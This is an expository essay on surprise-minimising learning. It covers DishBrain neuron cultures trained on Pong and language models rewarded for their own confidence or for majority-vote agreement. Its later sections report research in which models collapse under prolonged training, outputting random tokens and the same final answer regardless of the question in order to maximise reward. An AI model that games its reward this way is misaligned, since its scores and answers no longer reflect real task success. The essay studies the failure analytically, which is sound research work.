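An agent must give up some reward to gain predictability when the option with the highest average reward has an uncertain outcome. Suppose the agent can take 1 point for certain, or a gamble that pays 10 points one time in five and nothing otherwise. The gamble averages 2 points. If the agent observes the result, the gamble also has an average surprise of 0.50 nats, even after the agent has learned the odds. With a weight of α on surprise, the gamble's combined score is 2 − 0.50α, so when α is above 2 the agent takes the certain point and gives up half its average reward.

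Better training can't remove this loss of task reward, because the agent is correctly optimising the combined reward. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that policies that use few bits will often earn less on the training task, and call this limitation "likely irreconcilable".

The entropy penalty doesn't reliably provide the safety for which a designer might accept a lower average reward. Suppose a different gamble gives either 1 point or 3 with equal probability. It also averages 2 points, and it never gives less than the certain option. But its average surprise is 0.69 nats, so the agent rejects it at any α above 1.44. Entropy depends on the probabilities, not on the amounts, so the penalty is larger for this gamble than for the one that usually gives nothing.

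## Neurons in a dish trained with predictable and unpredictable stimulation

A designer can also leave the learner's objective alone and change what happens when the learner fails. If the learner tends to avoid unpredictable input, giving it such input after each failure should teach it to succeed. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) tested this on living neurons that moved the paddle in a simplified version of Pong. Kagan works at Cortical Labs, a Melbourne company that builds computers from neurons, and Friston, whose free energy principle predicts this tendency, was a co-author. The researchers followed every hit with predictable stimulation and every miss with unpredictable stimulation, and measured whether the neurons missed less often over time.

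### How a culture plays Pong

The neurons came from mouse embryos or from human stem cells. The researchers grew them in a single layer of roughly a million cells on a chip with about 26,000 electrodes. The system, called DishBrain, recorded from 1,024 electrodes at a time and used eight others to stimulate the cells. It worked as a loop:

1. The ball's height relative to the paddle determined which of the eight electrodes delivered pulses. The pulse rate gave the ball's distance, rising from 4 per second at the far wall to 40 per second at the paddle.
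2. Every 10 milliseconds, the program counted spikes, the brief electrical discharges of neurons, in fixed "motor" areas of the chip. More activity in one pair of areas moved the paddle up, and more activity in the other pair moved it down.
3. After a hit, all eight electrodes pulsed together at 100 times per second for a tenth of a second, and the game went on.
4. After a miss, pulses arrived at random electrodes and random times for four seconds. A four-second pause followed, and then the ball set off again in a random direction.

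The program also scaled the activity of each motor area towards a common level, because a culture with more active cells on one side would otherwise have driven the paddle to one end of its range. In the main experiments the program contained no learning algorithm, so any improvement had to come from the cells.

*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 69 rallies per 20-minute session. Each miss led to eight seconds of irregular stimulation and pauses, so these took up about 46% of the session, and the average rally lasted about nine seconds.

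### A link that the trainer builds in

In Tetris, losing is surprising because the game then empties the board. In DishBrain, the experimenters made the link between failure and surprise themselves. Suppose a culture misses a fraction q of the balls, and the stimulation that follows carries h_miss nats of surprise after a miss and h_hit after a hit. Then

average surprise per ball = h_hit + q (h_miss − h_hit)

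Stimulation after misses is irregular, so h_miss is the larger value and fewer misses mean less surprise. If the experimenters had swapped the two kinds of stimulation, a perfect surprise minimiser would have learned to miss every ball. The experimenters therefore chose how surprise correlates with score, much as a designer does when building a target distribution from a reward, and finding that correlation in the data would provide no information about Pong.

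The experiment was still a real test, because the cultures might not have learned at all. They never received the score, and they were given no instruction about which pulses to avoid. The experiment tests whether surprise can serve as a learning signal, but not whether surprise naturally correlates with success.

Neural tissue can also change its behaviour without a trainer's feedback. *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* describes earlier work in which a lamprey's brainstem steered a small robot. When the experimenters altered the sensitivity of the sensors on one side, the robot's behaviour changed over the long term, even without training stimulation. The experimenters had set no goal, so they could not judge whether the new behaviour was an improvement.

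### Improvement within twenty minutes

Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of each session with the last fifteen. Their main measure was average rally length, the number of hits per miss. In the table, t is the average change divided by its standard error.

| What moved the paddle | Sessions | Change in rally length |
|---|---|---|
| Human neurons (11 cultures) | 138 | Longer, t = 10.44 |
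| Mouse neurons (9 cultures) | 101 | Longer, t = 6.15 |
| Neurons at rest, with no stimulation (20 cultures) | 42 | No significant increase |
| Chips with liquid but no cells (6 chips) | 80 | No significant increase |
| Random noise in software (3 seeds) | 38 | No significant increase |

By the last fifteen minutes, both human and mouse cultures had longer rallies than all three control groups. The average improvement was about 0.9 standard deviations for human neurons and 0.6 for mouse neurons, calculated by dividing the t statistic by the square root of the number of sessions.

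These t values probably overstate the certainty. The p-value reported for the human neurons matches a test on 138 independent sessions, but those sessions came from only 11 cultures. In the worst case, all sessions from the same culture would change by the same amount, so the effective sample would be 11 human and 9 mouse cultures. The same effect sizes would then give a t value of about 2.9 for the human neurons, which is still significant at the usual 5% level, and about 1.8 for the mouse neurons, which is not.

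In the first five minutes, the human cultures did worse than the mouse cultures, the random noise and the chips without cells, so part of their improvement was catching up. The improvement also didn't last, since the cultures seemed to learn the game afresh in each session. The standard of play was modest, as Kagan and colleagues counted anything above three hits in a row as a long rally.

The controls rule out some simple explanations. The noise-driven paddle moved the most but did no better, so extra movement alone doesn't produce longer rallies. A more serious concern is that the recording electrodes might pick up the stimulation itself, so the signal for the ball's position could move the paddle without any neurons. The researchers suspected this in a pilot study after control chips seemed to play too well. They changed the program to ignore the motor areas whenever it sent a pulse, and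 the chips without cells then showed no learning.

### Silence after a miss

In a second experiment, Kagan and colleagues changed the feedback. They ran 486 sessions over three days and compared each culture's rallies with those it produced at rest.

| Condition | After a hit | After a miss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus (27 cultures) | Regular burst | Irregular pulses, then a random restart | Rallies grew longer, and ended longest |
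| Silent (17 cultures) | Nothing | No stimulation for the same time, then a random restart | No significant growth, but longer rallies than with no feedback |
| No feedback (15 cultures) | Nothing | The ball bounces off the back wall and play continues | No significant growth, and the shortest rallies |

The silent condition raises the dark room problem. Eight seconds without input are easy to predict, so a culture that learned only to make its input predictable might learn to miss the ball. Kagan and colleagues reply that the silence ends with the ball moving in a random direction, whereas a hit keeps the game predictable.

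As a rough calculation, suppose the ball can restart in eight equally likely directions. A miss in the silent condition then adds ln 8, or 2.1 nats, of entropy. If each of 20 irregular pulses goes to one of eight electrodes at random, the stimulus condition adds another 20 × ln 8, or 41.6 nats, before counting the random timing. With no feedback, the ball's path stays predictable and a miss adds nothing. Entropy per miss ranks the three conditions in the same order as the cultures' final performance, and Kagan and colleagues interpret the result this way.

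The order could have other explanations, though. A miss interrupts the game most forcefully in the stimulus condition and not at all in the condition without feedback. The silent condition also removes the regular burst after a hit, so the comparison can't show whether the cultures learned from the burst, the irregular pulses or both.

Pong restarts the ball after a miss, so the silent condition comes closest to testing a link between surprise and failure that is built into the game. The evidence for learning in that condition is weak. Those cultures did better than the ones without feedback, but their rallies didn't get significantly longer during a session.

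### Surprise, or some other property of the pulses

Unpredictability was only one of several differences between the two kinds of feedback:

| | After a hit | After a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | The same every time | Random places and times |
| Voltage | 75 mV | 150 mV |
| Pulse rate | 100 per second | 5 per second |
| Duration | 0.1 seconds | 4 seconds, plus a 4-second pause |

Any of these could affect a neuron. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the fast burst might stabilise connections between cells, since high firing rates are known to strengthen them. They also suggest that the irregular pulses might break up connections that had led to a miss. They see this as a possible mechanism behind the free energy principle, but it would also work if the cells predicted nothing and only responded to the strength and rate of the pulses. The NESS (2022), a science blog, gives a similar account,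 in which neurons sometimes fire in the right direction by chance and the stimulation that follows reinforces them.

Irregular stimulation doesn't always disrupt a network. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a 2025 review of training in such cultures, discusses random background stimulation as a stabilising influence.

A cleaner experiment would use the same voltage, number of pulses and duration after hits and misses, and vary only whether the pulses came in a fixed or a random order. Half the cultures would get the random order after hits. If unpredictability drives the learning, those cultures should learn to miss. Another control would replay one culture's feedback to a second culture, regardless of how the second one played. Kagan and colleagues list stimulation decoupled from the game as a future experiment, and acknowledge that the statistics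 of the stimulation differed between their conditions.

They also looked for surprise inside the cultures by dividing the chip into 18 groups of electrodes and computing, for each tenth of a second, the entropy of whether a spike occurred. As the theory predicted, entropy was lower during play than at rest, and it rose after irregular stimulation. However, this measure also rises when neurons fire more. If the probability of a spike increases from 0.1 to 0.2, the entropy increases from 0.47 to 0.72 bits.

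To allow for this, Kagan and colleagues divided the entropy by the number of spikes, but this adjusted measure rises when neurons fire less. Dividing the same two figures by the spike probabilities gives 4.7 and 3.6. This may explain the odd result that adjusted entropy was even higher after silence than after irregular stimulation, since cutting off the input could have reduced firing. Both measures rose after irregular stimulation, which is harder to attribute to the firing rate alone.

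There is separate evidence that cultures can learn the structure of uncertain input. *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025) describes 27 experiments in which hidden sources determined, with some randomness, which electrodes stimulated the cells. Over repeated sessions, the neurons' responses came to distinguish the sources. This supports the part of Friston's theory about perception, but DishBrain relies on the part about action.

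### The dispute over sentience

Most of the public argument was about the title. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), published in the same journal, challenged the claim that a single layer of neurons had shown intelligent and sentient behaviour. The letter, which had 30 signatories, defended many scientists' negative reaction as legitimate. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones had already told the Science Media Centre, which supplies expert comment to journalists, that the cultures showed simple but scientifically important circuit responses.

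Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, answered that they had used "sentience" in a technical sense, which their original paper defined as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They compared this with the technical use of "surprise" in their field. They agreed that papers should include glossaries and that their introduction had left out some earlier work. They didn't discuss the amount or timing of the stimulation. On their definition, the cultures could count as sentient even if they learned from the voltage of the pulses rather than their unpredictability.

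### Learning speed compared with artificial agents

Khajehnejad and colleagues compared the cultures with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO. They limited each algorithm to 70 rallies, about as many as a culture plays in 20 minutes, and trained it from 150 random seeds. Both human and mouse cultures significantly increased their hits per rally within that limit, but none of the algorithms did, whether they received images or the positions of the ball and paddle.

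Seventy rallies is very little training for these algorithms, so the result concerns how fast they learn, not how well each could eventually play. Their inputs also made the task harder. One version gave them the difference between the last two sets of ball and paddle positions instead of the current positions. A ball that moves down by one pixel produces the same difference anywhere on the screen, so this input described movement but not location. The image version also used differences, so a stationary paddle disappeared from the input, and Khajehnejad and colleagues note that this lowered the performance of all three algorithms. A third version, meant to resemble the cultures' input, gave the ball's position but not the paddle's, whereas the electrodes in DishBrain signalled the ball's height relative to the paddle.

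The algorithms also learned from a reward instead of from irregular stimulation, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the learner from that of the training signal. Training SMiRL on the same sequence of pulses would be a closer test of whether systems learn quickly from surprise.

In *Embodied Neurocomputation* (2026), Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues from Cortical Labs and Honda replaced Pong with a grid in which cultures had to follow a gradient resembling a smell. They tried about 1,300 ways of encoding the information, over more than 4,000 hours, and found 12 that consistently led to learning. With these encodings, the cultures did significantly better than DQN agents given the same number of interactions, whose settings the researchers had also optimised. Choosing the best 12 of 1,300 tends to pick some lucky runs as well as good encodings, so the advantage over DQN would probably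 shrink on new cultures.

Cultured neurons have also been used to direct a robot dog (McRae, 2026, *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*) and have learned to play Doom, though not very well (Hashemi, 2026, *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip*). For the question of surprise, the feedback matters more than the task. Zhou and colleagues searched over encodings and left optimising the feedback to future work, so their 12 successes don't show whether a culture learns because failure is unpredictable or merely because failure has a consequence the culture can detect.

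## Language models rewarded for their own confidence

A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then draws one. In 2025, several research groups trained such models on mathematics and programming problems without giving them the correct answers, and rewarded them only for confidence in what they wrote. On several mathematics benchmarks, these models scored within three percentage points of models trained on correct answers.

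### Confidence as low entropy

For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The token fixes the next state completely, since the new text is just the old text plus that token. Next-state entropy is therefore zero, and all the randomness comes from the model's own choices. If hₜ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for token t, the entropy of a whole text y is

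H(y) = E[ Σ hₜ ]

Suppose a model writes two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. After A, the second token is certain, and after B, either of two tokens is equally likely. The first token contributes 0.325 nats of entropy and the second contributes 0.1 × 0.693 nats, for a total of 0.394. The three possible texts have probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and their entropy is also 0.394 nats.

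When a language model answers a question on its own, the only randomness comes from its choice of tokens, so rewarding confident choices lowers the entropy of the entire trajectory. In Tetris or Doom, a player who acts with complete certainty still faces random blocks and fireballs. SMiRL's reward targets the entropy of states pooled over an episode, which a language model's confidence doesn't lower. The text grows with every token, so no state recurs. A 500-token answer passes through 500 different states once each, and their pooled entropy is ln 500, or 6.21 nats, however confident the model was in each token.

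### The rewards, and training on correct answers

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, tried two rewards. One is the log-probability of the whole answer, which is simply its surprise with the sign changed. The other is minus the sum of the token entropies. RENT, a method from Prabhudesai and colleagues, averages those entropies over the length of the answer, according to the survey of such rewards in He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*

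*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Intuitor, a method that rewards a model for "self-certainty", which measures how far the model's probabilities are from giving every token an equal chance. The method in *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples many answers to a question and rewards each one that matches the most common answer.

In the formulas below, n is the number of tokens in the answer, pₜ is the probability the model gave to the token it drew at step t, πₜ is its probability distribution over all tokens at that step, and U is the distribution that gives every token the same probability.

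| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Sequence probability (Agarwal and colleagues) | Σ log pₜ |
| Token entropy (Agarwal and colleagues) | −Σ hₜ |
| Average token entropy (RENT) | −(1/n) Σ hₜ |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | (1/n) Σ KL(U‖πₜ) |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 1 if the final answer matches the most common one, otherwise 0 |

Unlike sequence probability, the entropy and self-certainty rewards depend only on the model's probabilities before it draws a token, not on which token it draws. On average, a token therefore earns credit only for how certain the model becomes afterwards, which favours text that makes later tokens more predictable. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model can raise its self-certainty by writing out more detailed steps, and their larger model did write much longer answers. In tests of RENT, accuracy correlated most strongly with confidence in the tokens near the final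 answer and hardly at all with confidence in the early tokens.

The researchers compared their models with ones trained on correct answers using RLOO or GRPO, two algorithms that sample several answers to each question and score each answer relative to the others. The main results are for Alibaba's Qwen models. The number in a model's name gives its size in billions of parameters.

| Source | Model and test | Reward | Before (%) | Without correct answers (%) | With correct answers (%) |
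|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average of five maths benchmarks | Token entropy | 24.9 | 42.9 | 43.9 (RLOO), 42.1 (GRPO) |
| Agarwal and colleagues | The same | Share of samples giving the same answer | 24.9 | 40.7 | 43.9 (RLOO), 42.1 (GRPO) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | Self-certainty | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues | The same | Majority vote | 54.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 |
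| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, LiveCodeBench (programming) | Self-certainty | 9.3 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

On two programming benchmarks, Agarwal and colleagues found averages of 27.0% for token entropy, 27.5% for RLOO and 25.4% for GRPO. Both models in the last row of the table were trained only on mathematics, and the one trained without correct answers transferred better to programming.

These methods can depend on correct answers even when the reward does not use them. Agarwal and colleagues used a validation set to decide when to stop each run early, and they presumably scored it against correct answers. When a reward becomes harmful later in training, the results depend heavily on choosing a good stopping point.

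Zuo and colleagues trained each model on the test questions themselves, without the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. They report that this training works nearly as well as training on the same questions with the answers supplied.

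### Turning the most common answer into the only answer

A model can improve at mathematics without being told which answers are correct. The simplest explanation is sharpening, in which training makes the model always give the answer it previously gave most often.

On six of ten hypothetical questions, a model answers correctly 60% of the time. On the other four, it answers correctly 30% of the time, and its most common answer is wrong. Its accuracy is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 30%, or 48%. After complete sharpening, the model always gives its most common answer, which is right on the six and wrong on the four, so its accuracy rises to 60%. With four questions of the first kind and six of the second, accuracy falls from 42% to 40%.

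A question gains 40 points if its top answer is correct and loses 30 if it is wrong. Training therefore raises the average score if the top answer is correct on more than 3/7 of the questions, or about 43%. In the first case, anyone could reach 60% without training by sampling many answers to each question and taking a vote. On this account, training makes the vote unnecessary but adds no knowledge.

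He and colleagues derive the same process for the majority-vote reward. Training usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. If p is the probability of the majority answer, the best policy under one round of votes gives it a probability of

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 60% rises to 80%, 92% and 97% over three rounds. A real training step moves the probability in the same direction, but not as far. They prove that the probability converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every step makes it more likely.

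They then trained a Qwen3-1.7B model on 25 questions, one at a time, with the sequence-probability reward averaged over length. On 22 questions, the model kept its initial answer, correct or not, and grew more confident in it. On the other three, its answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

Rewarding the probability of the whole text can also favour a different answer from the one a vote would pick. Suppose a model reaches the answer 12 through 50 derivations, each with a probability of 1%, and the answer 15 through a single derivation with a probability of 10%. A vote would pick 12, but the most probable text ends in 15. This could matter in practice because derivations of a correct answer can vary widely in wording.

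### Why wrong votes do less damage than expected

Zuo and colleagues trained a model that ended up better than the majority vote of the model it started from, which sharpening alone can't explain. In a study by He and colleagues, a model trained on 32 questions for which its initial majority answer was almost always wrong still improved on two other sets of competition problems. It is unclear how training on one question helped with others.

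Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation. A training step adds up the changes from a whole batch of questions and applies the total to a single set of parameters. They found that less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to a question came from that question itself. In the first batch of 256 questions for Qwen3-4B, the majority answer was wrong on 76. They estimate that the combined update still made a correct answer more likely on 82% of those 76.

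This happens because correct labels push the model's parameters in partly the same direction, while wrong ones push in unrelated directions. If 200 correct labels each pushed one unit the same way, they would add up to 200 units, while 56 wrong labels each pushing one unit in unrelated directions would add up to only about √56, or 7.5 units. Real updates overlap far less neatly, but Wilson and colleagues found the same pattern in five models. The errors from majority votes were no more aligned than those from a random reward.

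The harm from errors therefore depends on whether they have something in common. When Wilson and colleagues reversed 20% of the correct labels at random, the expected update for Qwen3-1.7B still pointed in the right direction, with a cosine of about 1. When they reversed the same share by a fixed rule based on answer length, the cosine dropped to 0.29. When the rule reversed 31%, the cosine was −0.13, so training would have made the model worse.

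Confidence rewards make this kind of shared error because they favour the same style of text on every question. Even with a correction for length, Intuitor's reward had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.97 on Qwen models and only 0.76 to 0.79 on two instruction-tuned Llama models. Majority voting's cosine stayed close to 1 on both families.

The agreement holds better for a single step than for a whole run. After 20 steps on Qwen3-4B, the accuracy of single answers to MATH-500 questions had risen by 23.7 points with majority votes as the reward and by 26.2 points with correct answers. The accuracy of a vote over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority votes, but to 84.5% with correct answers. Majority-vote training made individual answers agree with the vote much more often but did not make the vote much more accurate. These were short runs on one model, with two runs per reward, so the size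 of the gap is uncertain.

### Collapse under prolonged training

A model can get the highest possible majority-vote reward by giving the same answer to every question, which is the equivalent of staying in a dark room. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned to do almost exactly this. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, majority-vote training at first kept pace with training on correct answers. Performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final performance of the model trained on correct answers. Then the reward rose sharply and accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write essentially random tokens, followed by the same final answer almost regardless of the question.

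*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a model reasoned correctly but then answered 0 to match the other samples. To address this, the paper uses the model's answers to a question to supervise its training on a rephrased version, and vice versa.

The random tokens may seem odd in a model whose reward comes from agreement. The entropy of a text that ends in an answer has two parts:

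H(text) = H(answer) + H(text | answer)

Majority voting rewards the model for lowering the entropy of its final answer, but not the entropy of the rest of its text. Shafayat and colleagues report that after the collapse the text had very high entropy, although the final answers hardly varied. So majority voting reliably minimises only the entropy of the answer.

He and colleagues tested five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B, also with DAPO. Performance under all of them rose and then fell, and changing the settings mostly changed when the fall came. With the most stable settings they could find, it came after about 1,000 steps. Self-certainty and majority voting declined most slowly. The other three failed in ways that depended on how the reward treats length, as a comparison of three invented answers shows:

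| Answer | Total entropy (nats) | Average per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens of working, 0.3 nats each | 30 | 0.30 |
| A 20-token guess, 0.5 nats each | 10 | 0.50 |
| The same working, then 100 repeated tokens at 0.01 nats each | 31 | 0.155 |

Summing over tokens favors the guess, while averaging favors the padded answer. In the experiment, a reward that multiplied the token probabilities together led to very brief answers, while rewards that averaged entropy or log-probability over the text led to repetition. Agarwal and colleagues used sums, so their reward favored brief answers more than rambling ones.

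Small training sets seem to be much safer. Over 600 steps, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 questions, but training on 512 or more always led to collapse. They think a model can memorise its most likely answers to a few questions without changing much else. Zuo and colleagues may have reported such steady gains because they trained on small benchmarks. Collapse on larger sets also limits the method's usefulness, because the appeal of training without correct answers is that it can draw on a large supply of unlabelled questions.

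Someone who trains on a larger set has to know when to stop. Shafayat and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of questions with known answers. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead tracks how dominant the leading answer is and how often it changes. Both can be computed without known answers, but a dominant answer can be wrong. The paper notes that majority votes are a reliable reward only while the correct answer holds the majority.

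He and colleagues found that, across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority voting gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. They recommend this as a low-compute test of which model to train. They say the test requires no correct answers, but they define collapse as the point where the reward's accuracy, measured against correct answers, falls below 1%.

### What the early gains consist of

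In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.2% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems, before training and 71.1% after training on its own confidence. The score probably rose because the model went from producing mostly repetitive text to producing readable answers, not because it learned arithmetic.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, separated the two kinds of improvement. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on its own confidence and sorted its answers to nearly 500 MATH500 questions by whether they were correct and whether they were in the required format:

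| Training steps | Correct, right format | Correct, wrong format | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

(The paper gives the last total as 235, apparently because it swapped the totals for correct and incorrect answers.) Over the first 20 steps, a grader that accepts only the right format would accept 28 more answers, even though the number of correct answers fell by two. Both measures fell after that.

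Zhang and colleagues link the decline to less frequent use of words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which often appear where the model is uncertain what to write next. In Qwen3-1.7B, the frequency of these words fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps of training on self-certainty. They argue that when the model uses fewer of these words, it commits too early to its first idea.

If most of the early gain is better formatting, a model that already follows instructions should gain little. Zhang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models, which have had further training on how to respond to requests, improved little, and some got worse. They attribute this to lower initial entropy, which was 0.38 in one instruction-tuned model and 0.81 in its base model. To test this, they blended the weights of the two models in various proportions. A blend with an entropy of 0.49 improved a good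 deal and one with 0.44 hardly did, which is a large change in outcome for a small difference in entropy. The blends also differed in how much instruction tuning they contained, so entropy may not have been the cause.

Majority voting did better with instruction-tuned models, although Zuo and colleagues had the advantage of training on the test questions. Their method raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. With Agarwal and colleagues' token-entropy reward, the same model's average over five mathematics benchmarks rose only from 19.6% to 19.9%, while training on correct answers raised it to 25.6%. These results fit Wilson and colleagues' finding that majority voting pushes the training of Llama models in nearly the right direction, while a confidence reward is further off.

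Results on Qwen models need particular caution. According to *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) found that random or incorrect rewards sometimes matched correct ones. Rahman, Shen and colleagues add that techniques that work on one model family often fail on others. If a random reward can improve a model, an equal improvement from a confidence reward is poor evidence that confidence was a good guide to correctness.

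Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between model families to what the models learned beforehand. Qwen models had already been trained on a lot of mathematics. After the researchers trained a Llama model on more mathematical text and then on worked examples with explicit reasoning, it also improved under weak supervision, including rewards it generated itself. The worked examples were essential, and the extra text strengthened their effect.

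Qwen may also have improved because it was already familiar with the test questions, but that is apparently not the only explanation. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* describes a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on data with the test material removed. Minimising entropy on a single unlabelled example for about ten steps still improved the model's mathematics, logic and programming. One example can't teach all that, so the training must have changed how the model used abilities it already had.

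### A law relating entropy and performance

Cui and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula to models in training on correct answers, which Zhang and colleagues quote as

R = −a exp(H) + b

Here R is performance, H is the average entropy of the model's token choices, and a and b are constants. With invented values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, performance is 0.26 at an entropy of 1 nat, 0.47 at half a nat and 0.60 at zero. Each further drop in entropy brings less improvement, and performance cannot exceed b − a. According to the formula, a model whose entropy reaches zero early in training cannot improve any further.

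Rewarding correct answers makes them more likely, which raises performance and lowers entropy at the same time, so the correlation doesn't show that lowering entropy improves the model. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise gives a single wrong alternative, the entropy of its answer is 0.67 nats. Rewarding the correct answer until its probability reaches 90% lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats. Rewarding the wrong answer until it reaches 90% lowers the entropy by the same amount, but accuracy falls to 10%. Entropy therefore can't determine accuracy, even though a curve fitted only to training that rewards correct answers would appear to show a general relationship between them.

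Experiments by He and colleagues include something close to the second case. Training with majority voting lowered entropy faster than training on correct answers, but accuracy fell after early gains. They also found that base models started with higher entropy than versions trained on worked examples, but collapsed sooner. They conclude that sharpening causes entropy to fall, and that this fall doesn't determine whether sharpening helps.

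Training a model to raise its entropy can help too. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* discusses an earlier experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved by 27.4% on MATH500 when training rewarded only higher entropy, not correct answers. Agarwal and colleagues point out that such training eventually collapses, but so does training to lower entropy. If a Qwen model's score rises at first whether training raises or lowers entropy, the direction probably doesn't cause the early gain.

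Agarwal and colleagues also lowered entropy without training, by adjusting the model's probabilities during generation. This raised the average score of three instruction-tuned models on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 to 2.2 points. Training on token entropy had added 18 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score. The comparison is loose because that model had not been instruction-tuned and had more to gain from better formatting, but it suggests that lower entropy by itself accounts for only a small part of the improvement.
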